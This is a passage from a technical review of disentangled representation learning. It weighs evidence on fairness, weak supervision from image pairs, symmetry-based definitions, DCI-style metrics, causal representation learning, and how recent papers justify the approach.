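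A "separate" code can therefore mean one that gives each factor its own latent, or one that makes the remaining latents independent of sex. These meanings coincide in dSprites but conflict here. Deleting the sex latent guarantees demographic parity only with the second kind of code, which has to discard some information about the qualification.

### Tests on real data up to 2026

*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the shared information its own group of latents. In photographs of faces, this group might encode a moustache or makeup, which are related to sex and possibly also to the target. Training uses labels for both the target and the sensitive attribute. The researchers compared their model with FFVAE and several others on two tasks, recognising a smile in CelebA's photographs of celebrities and telling whether someone in UTKFace was over 35. Sex was the sensitive attribute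 in both.

They reported the parity gap and a gap in equalized odds. Equalized odds requires that people with the same true label receive each prediction at the same rate in every group, so a perfect predictor satisfies it even when the target is correlated with sex.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Creager and colleagues | 89.2% | 0.072 | 0.076 |
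| CelebA | Ma and colleagues | 92.3% | 0.112 | 0.021 |
| UTKFace | Creager and colleagues | 76.6% | 0.201 | 0.269 |
| UTKFace | Ma and colleagues | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.045 |

On UTKFace the newer model was better on all three measures. On CelebA it was more accurate and had a smaller equalized-odds gap, but its parity gap was larger. The larger parity gap makes sense because the model's predictor may use the shared latents and so keeps some information related to sex. Which model is fairer on CelebA depends on the definition of fairness, and disentanglement doesn't determine which definition people should use. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show how much either model improves on standard training.

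*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares its method with standard training, using averages over four diagnostic tasks and groups defined by combinations of demographic attributes. The method reduced the equalized-odds gap from 15.41% to 10.86%. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, fell only from 83.80% to 83.36%. The improvement is useful, although over two thirds of the gap remained. The method combines three components, so the results don't show how much disentanglement contributed.

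*Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (2024) examined this question on credit and social-network data, using a method that separates information about the sensitive attribute and then masks it. On two of three datasets, separation alone gave less fair and less accurate predictions than masking alone. On the third, it gave fairer and more accurate ones. Using both steps worked best on all three, so separation seems to help here mainly when something also stops the predictor from using the sensitive part.

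### Separation without readable latents

None of these methods needs a person to interpret the latents. In the study with independent factors, the trees could ignore a latent that didn't help prediction, whether or not anyone knew what it meant. FFVAE requires someone to know which latent to delete, but the training labels determine that in advance, and the other latents can remain uninterpretable. Even for β-VAE, the researchers found the latent to delete by its correlation with labels, without looking at traversals.

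A readable latent can also fail to provide the necessary separation, like the β-VAE latent for celebrity faces that merged age and sex.

Creager and colleagues tested separation by deleting the sensitive latent and training a new classifier to predict the attribute from the rest of the code. In the correlated dSprites data, other factors also help predict shape, so they compared this classifier with one that received the true values of those factors. An auditor can run this check without knowing what any latent represents, but needs labels for the attribute. Readable latents could be more useful when nobody has thought to label an attribute, because a person might notice that a latent tracks skin tone and decide to test it.

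## How researchers restated the case after the negative results

The 2019 theorem rules out disentanglement only when a learner has neither a suitable bias nor any supervision. Some researchers therefore continued to claim the same benefits but added a little supervision. Others divided disentanglement into several properties, or treated recovering the factors as a goal in itself.

### Learning from pairs of pictures

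Two neighbouring frames of a video usually share most of their factors. A robot's arm may have moved while the lighting and background stayed the same. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) used such pairs as supervision. Training requires no information about which factors changed, or how many, as long as some stayed the same.

The heart pictures show why pairs help. Suppose the heart moves right between two pictures but keeps its height. In the separate code, the latent for height stays the same. In the code that stores the sum and difference of the two positions, both latents change, even though only the horizontal position did. Pairs therefore let a learner distinguish the two codes, which it can't do from single pictures.

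Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assumed that a process draws independent factor values for the first picture, then keeps a random subset of them for the second and redraws the other k. If k is known, the data are unlimited and the shared subset varies enough from pair to pair, any model that exactly reproduces the distribution of pairs must be disentangled, up to the order and scaling of its latents.

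Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, estimates which latents to share:

1. Encode both pictures, which gives two bell curves for each latent.
2. For each latent, compute the KL divergence δ between its two curves.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δ.
4. Replace the two curves with their average for every latent below the threshold.
5. Decode both pictures and train with the usual VAE objective.

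If five latents have δ values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 6.0, the threshold is 3.05. The model averages the first four across the pictures, so only the last can differ between them. Averaging a latent that carried information about the changed factor would make the reconstructions worse, so training pushes that information into the last latent. A β of 1 worked best in most cases, so the heavier penalty that defines β-VAE rarely helped.

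The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones. The table shows median DCI Disentanglement for Ada-GVAE and for whichever of six unsupervised methods did best:

| Dataset | Best unsupervised method | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | 70.9% | 94.6% |
| Cars3D | 27.8% | 54.0% |
| dSprites | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| MPI3D | 28.7% | 40.1% |
| SmallNORB | 32.7% | 33.8% |

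Pairs helped a great deal on most datasets, but only the 3DShapes models came close to having one latent per factor. The researchers used the true factor values to make the pairs, so each pair satisfied the assumptions. They left datasets with unobserved factors to future work.

### Whether one model delivered all the benefits

Locatello and colleagues then tested their models on several tasks and described the representations as "simultaneously useful" for all of them. They chose models by reconstruction loss, which requires no labels. A low loss means that the model can rebuild both pictures in a pair even after averaging the latents that the pictures seem to share.

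The covariate shift test trained boosted trees to predict one factor while another was held fixed, for example shape from pictures of red objects only. It then tested them on objects of every other colour. Models with lower loss and higher disentanglement scores generally did better. Accuracy was usually lower than without the shift, though the ranges of accuracy with and without it overlapped considerably. The encoder had seen all the colours in training, so this result supports the same narrow kind of transfer as the robot experiments by Dittadi and colleagues.

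They repeated the 2019 fairness test with independent factors. A lower loss correlated with lower unfairness about as strongly as a high disentanglement score did. On the reasoning puzzles, which they ran only on 3DShapes, a lower loss correlated with higher accuracy early in training but not later.

These results don't establish that the same models did well on everything. The paper reports a separate rank correlation between the loss and each task, without following individual models from one task to the next. If a low loss correlates with success on tasks A and B at strengths r_A and r_B, the correlation between the tasks can be as low as

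$$r_A r_B-\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}$$

If both correlations are 0.6, the correlation between the two tasks could be as low as 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so models that do well on one task could tend to do worse on the other. That would be surprising here, but a table of how a few chosen models performed on every task would have settled it. 3DShapes was also the only dataset used in all the tests, and it is the one the models disentangled almost perfectly.

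The loss also partly measures how much information a code keeps, as well as how disentangled it is, because a model can't rebuild a picture from a code that has lost information. The researchers didn't compare equally informative codes, although others later did for the puzzles and the robot. Their introduction lists interpretability among the benefits of disentangling, but none of these tests measured interpretability.

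### A definition based on transformations

In December 2018, a month after the first version of the large study, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind proposed a formal definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. They started from the changes that can happen in a world instead of a list of factors. In their example, an object moves around a grid and changes colour in steps around a colour wheel. If it leaves one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. Horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes each form a group, in the mathematical sense that one can combine and undo them. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each affected by only one of these groups.

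Let w be the state of the world, g a change and f the function that gives the representation of each state. The representation has to satisfy

$$f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)$$

Changing the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then making the matching change to the code. For a grid with N columns, N rows and N colours, one solution is

$$f(x,y,c)=\left(\cos\theta_x,\ \sin\theta_x,\ \cos\theta_y,\ \sin\theta_y,\ \cos\theta_c,\ \sin\theta_c\right),\qquad \theta_k=\frac{2\pi k}{N}$$

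The code represents each of the three factors with a cosine and a sine, so it uses six latents. Each pair gives a point on a circle, and a step to the right moves the first point 1/N of the way around. This code is disentangled under the new definition, as are the two latents that the β-VAE used for rotation.

The definition also allows any choice of axes. The sum-and-difference code for the heart therefore counts as disentangled, because moving the heart right shifts the code along one fixed direction and moving it up shifts the code along another. But such a code can fail the β-VAE metric, and it doesn't give each factor its own latent, which several of the old promises depend on.

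In other cases the definition rules out a separation that people might expect, such as separate latents for an object's rotation about each of three axes in space. The result of turning an object about one axis and then another depends on the order, so these rotations don't split into independent groups and have to share one subspace.

The definition applies to a division into groups that has already been chosen. One could divide the grid's changes into position and colour, or into horizontal position, vertical position and colour, and some divisions may mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues suggested that an agent could discover the useful divisions by acting in the world. A 2019 follow-up described interaction as a requirement in its title, *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*.

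Higgins and colleagues still hoped for efficient learning and better generalization. They argued that a model learning a later task could ignore some subspaces or recombine values from several. If each change also acts on the code as a linear transformation, an agent should learn much more efficiently how its world behaves. Their paper is purely theoretical and tests none of these claims. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) repeats the general definition and the idea that linear transformations bring extra benefits.

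### Separate properties with separate uses

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams, who proposed DCI in 2018, had already divided disentanglement into three criteria. Other researchers renamed them, so two vocabularies are in use:

| Property | Name in DCI | What it requires | A use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | disentanglement | each latent responds to at most one factor | deleting one factor without losing another |
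| Compactness | completeness | each factor occupies one latent | controlling a factor with one slider |
| Explicitness | closest to informativeness | a predictor can recover the factors from the whole code | training a classifier on the code |

In DCI, "disentanglement" is thus the name of one criterion as well as of the whole idea. If P_ik is factor k's share of latent i's importance for predicting all K factors, the latent's score is

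$$D_i=1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik}$$

If there are four factors, a latent that matters for only one of them scores 1, a latent that matters equally for two scores 0.5, and a latent that matters equally for all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same calculation to the latents that predict a given factor.

Ridgeway and Mozer, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018), wanted to remove compactness from the definition of disentanglement. They accepted that compactness makes a representation easier to interpret, but argued that forcing it can make the representation less useful. They chose usefulness over interpretability, though researchers had earlier promised both.

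A single latent running from 0 to 360 degrees is an easy way to read an angle, but it jumps when the object completes a turn. Storing the angle as a sine and a cosine avoids the jump but takes two latents. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, computed the scores for four angles stored this way. With random forests as predictors, DCI gave 1.0 for modularity and 0.7 for compactness. The β-VAE metric gave 1.0, while MIG gave 0. Someone choosing a model by MIG would therefore reject a code that does well on the other metrics.

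Carbonneau and colleagues concluded that modularity matters more than compactness in practice, because many useful factors, such as a speaker's identity or the lighting in a picture, don't fit on one axis. They also wanted future scores to count a perfectly disentangled code as disentangled even after rotation. Such scores would fit the definition based on transformations, but someone using boosted trees could no longer tell from them that the factors don't line up with single latents.

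Existing disentanglement scores disagree about rotated codes. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports that one such code scores 0.96 on the β-VAE metric, 0.34 on the FactorVAE score and 0.17 on MIG, although its informativeness is 1.00. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) reports that several scores don't always reflect the one property they were meant to measure.

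Carbonneau and colleagues nevertheless open their review by saying that disentangled representations improve predictions and fairness, reduce the number of examples needed and offer interpretability, citing earlier work for each. Their own experiments use artificial codes to test disentanglement scores and do not test these benefits.

### How hard a code is to use

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extended the original criteria by separating the information in a code from the effort needed to use it. They train predictors of increasing size and plot the error against the size. Informativeness depends on the lowest error any predictor reaches, and explicitness depends on how quickly the error falls to that level as the predictors grow. Explicitness is 1 if the smallest predictor does as well as the largest, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line to its best possible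 value. The researchers also report the number of latents in the code, since larger codes are often easier to use.

These are their results for photographs of a robot arm. The first four scores use neural networks as predictors, and the last uses random forests. The "mixed factors" code spreads each true factor almost evenly over all the latents.

| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Explicitness | Explicitness, forests |
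|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Mixed factors | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The mixed code is perfectly easy for a neural network to use despite its very low disentanglement, but much harder for a random forest, which splits on one latent at a time. The β-VAE's code is clearly more disentangled than the VAE's but hardly easier for a neural network to use. These results agree with Ng's analysis of learners that do or don't favour single latents, and they mean that how easy a code is to use depends on the learner.

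Eastwood and colleagues also made 14 tasks from the factors and compared 30 codes. Half the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors, and half were to predict whether one factor was above its median. Explicitness correlated with performance at 0.96 for linear predictors and 0.88 for small random forests. With linear predictors, disentanglement and completeness correlated with performance much more weakly. The correlations for explicitness are high partly because it measures how well small predictors recover the factors, and the tasks are simple functions of those factors. But the comparison does show that explicitness is a better basis than disentanglement for choosing a code on which to train small linear predictors.

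### Recovering the factors as the goal

In the same paper, Eastwood and colleagues connect the scores to identifiability, a term from statistics. A model is identifiable if all versions that fit the data perfectly have the same latents, apart from stated ambiguities such as their order. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, a code with perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness recovers the factors, though their order may differ and each may be rescaled separately. With only perfect informativeness and explicitness, the code may still be a linear mixture of the factors.

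The theorem about pairs of pictures is also an identifiability result. Such a theorem can be correct even if recovering the factors makes no later task easier, so the negative findings about usefulness don't affect it, but they make it harder to explain why anyone should want the factors.

The review *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) defines the field's aim as discovering high-level causal variables from raw observations such as pixels. It drops the earlier requirement that these variables be statistically independent. Forks and knives tend to appear together, for instance, but a good representation should still treat them as separate objects. Instead, the mechanisms that produce each variable should be independent, so that one can change while the others keep working. Träuble and colleagues had shown that the usual VAE prior, by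 contrast, favours latents that mix factors when those factors are correlated.

The review's introduction still promises transfer and learning from fewer examples. If a new environment changes only a few mechanisms, an agent should be able to keep most of what it has learned and adapt the rest with little data. The introduction also argues for robustness when conditions change, but doesn't mention fairness or interpretable latent variables. Some of the case is openly speculative, including the suggestion, introduced with "we can speculate", that separate modules should tolerate changes to individual parts.

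Schölkopf and colleagues also limit the old promise that unlabelled data would reduce the need for labels. If x causes y, they expect the distribution of x to contain no information about how y depends on x, so unlabelled examples of x shouldn't help a learner predict y. They may help if y causes x, as when someone is told to write a 7. But if someone labels existing pictures, the picture causes the label. Unlabelled pictures could therefore help more with one set of digits than with another that looks identical. Bengio did not make this distinction in 2013 when he hoped to almost "pre-solve" any task.

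The causal approach still requires researchers to guess the tasks. Schölkopf and colleagues say that the right level of detail for the variables depends on the tasks of interest, and that a learner can separate only the variables for which it observes suitable changes.

*Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) also appeals to sample efficiency and generalization, but its method uses generalization to work out which variable is the cause, by comparing how well models generalize to a new distribution. Good transfer is then evidence that a model has found the right structure, as well as a benefit of having found it.

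### Interpreting networks that already work

Researchers can also study features to understand them, without expecting better performance. Much of this work starts from a trained network. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, notes that some pretrained encoders are useful for later tasks and have features that look disentangled, although nobody designed them that way. How to justify an interpretation of those features is still an open problem. Cunningham's method can use such an encoder to measure distances between inputs, then looks for directions around a single data point along which the data vary independently. In controlled tests where the true sources were known, the method recovered them. These tests don't establish whether people would find the directions meaningful.

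### How four recent papers open

In an introduction from May 2026, Cunningham is more guarded than most about the old benefits. Cunningham states directly that disentangled representations are interpretable, but attributes to others the claims that they help with supervised learning, transfer, learning from few examples and scientific analysis. Cunningham then writes that methods based on generative models "have not been shown to consistently deliver" representations useful for later tasks in practice.

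Three papers from 2025 make their case differently. The sample is far too small to represent the field, but it shows how much the word and its justification can vary:

| Paper | Benefits asserted | Benefits supported by citation | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham | interpretability | supervised learning, transfer, few examples, scientific analysis | recovery of known sources |
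| Dapueto and colleagues | interpretability | robustness, generalization | classification accuracy, disentanglement scores, match with hand-designed measurements |
| Jung and colleagues | robustness, interpretability | data efficiency | disentanglement scores, object-level tasks |
| Shen and colleagues | transfer to new environments, reuse of skills | generalization, controllability | success at physical tasks in simulation |

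None of the four introductions mentions fairness, although it remained the main goal of other recent work, such as the 2026 study of chest X-rays.

Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, put interpretability first while aiming for a good trade-off with accuracy. They trained Ada-GVAE on artificial shapes with known factors, then adapted it to pictures of plankton, yeast and human cells. On one plankton dataset, the latent that had encoded size in the artificial pictures correlated at −0.91 with the organism's measured area. The corresponding correlation for colour was −0.72, and the match for shape was weaker. This is good evidence that the size latent kept its meaning on real pictures, but it doesn't show that a biologist could use the latent to understand a classification.

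Their method also classified this plankton more accurately than an earlier one, at 94.6% compared with 75.5%. Both methods used the same approach to disentangling, but the new one started from features extracted by a large pretrained network instead of the raw pictures, so the improvement is weak evidence about the value of disentangling.

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, write that disentanglement "dramatically improves the data efficiency of learning", citing two sources. Their method swaps latents between two pictures and trains the model so that the result looks realistic and still matches the swapped code. For properties such as colour, each latent comes from one picture or the other. For objects, the model may combine any of the latents, because a scene can contain any selection of objects. The paper lists as its contributions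 the best DCI scores for properties and, for objects, results comparable to those of specialised methods. It gives data efficiency as a motivation but does not list it as a contribution. Chi and colleagues, by contrast, tested learning from 100 labels in their 2026 flow-matching paper.

*DETACH* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "disentangled" in another sense. One encoder receives information about a simulated character's surroundings and another receives the state of its body, but neither has to give each factor its own latent. The researchers tested the promised benefit directly by having the character attempt sequences of actions that included skills missing from its initial training. In a four-skill sequence that ended with sitting on a chair, its success rate averaged 72% per skill, compared with 55% for TokenHSI, an earlier system. For the sitting itself, the rates were 42% and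 1%. In a different sequence that ended with sitting on a sofa, the rates for sitting were 16% and 1%. Shen and colleagues also changed how the system combines its inputs, so the comparison with TokenHSI can't show how much of the gain came from separating the encoders.
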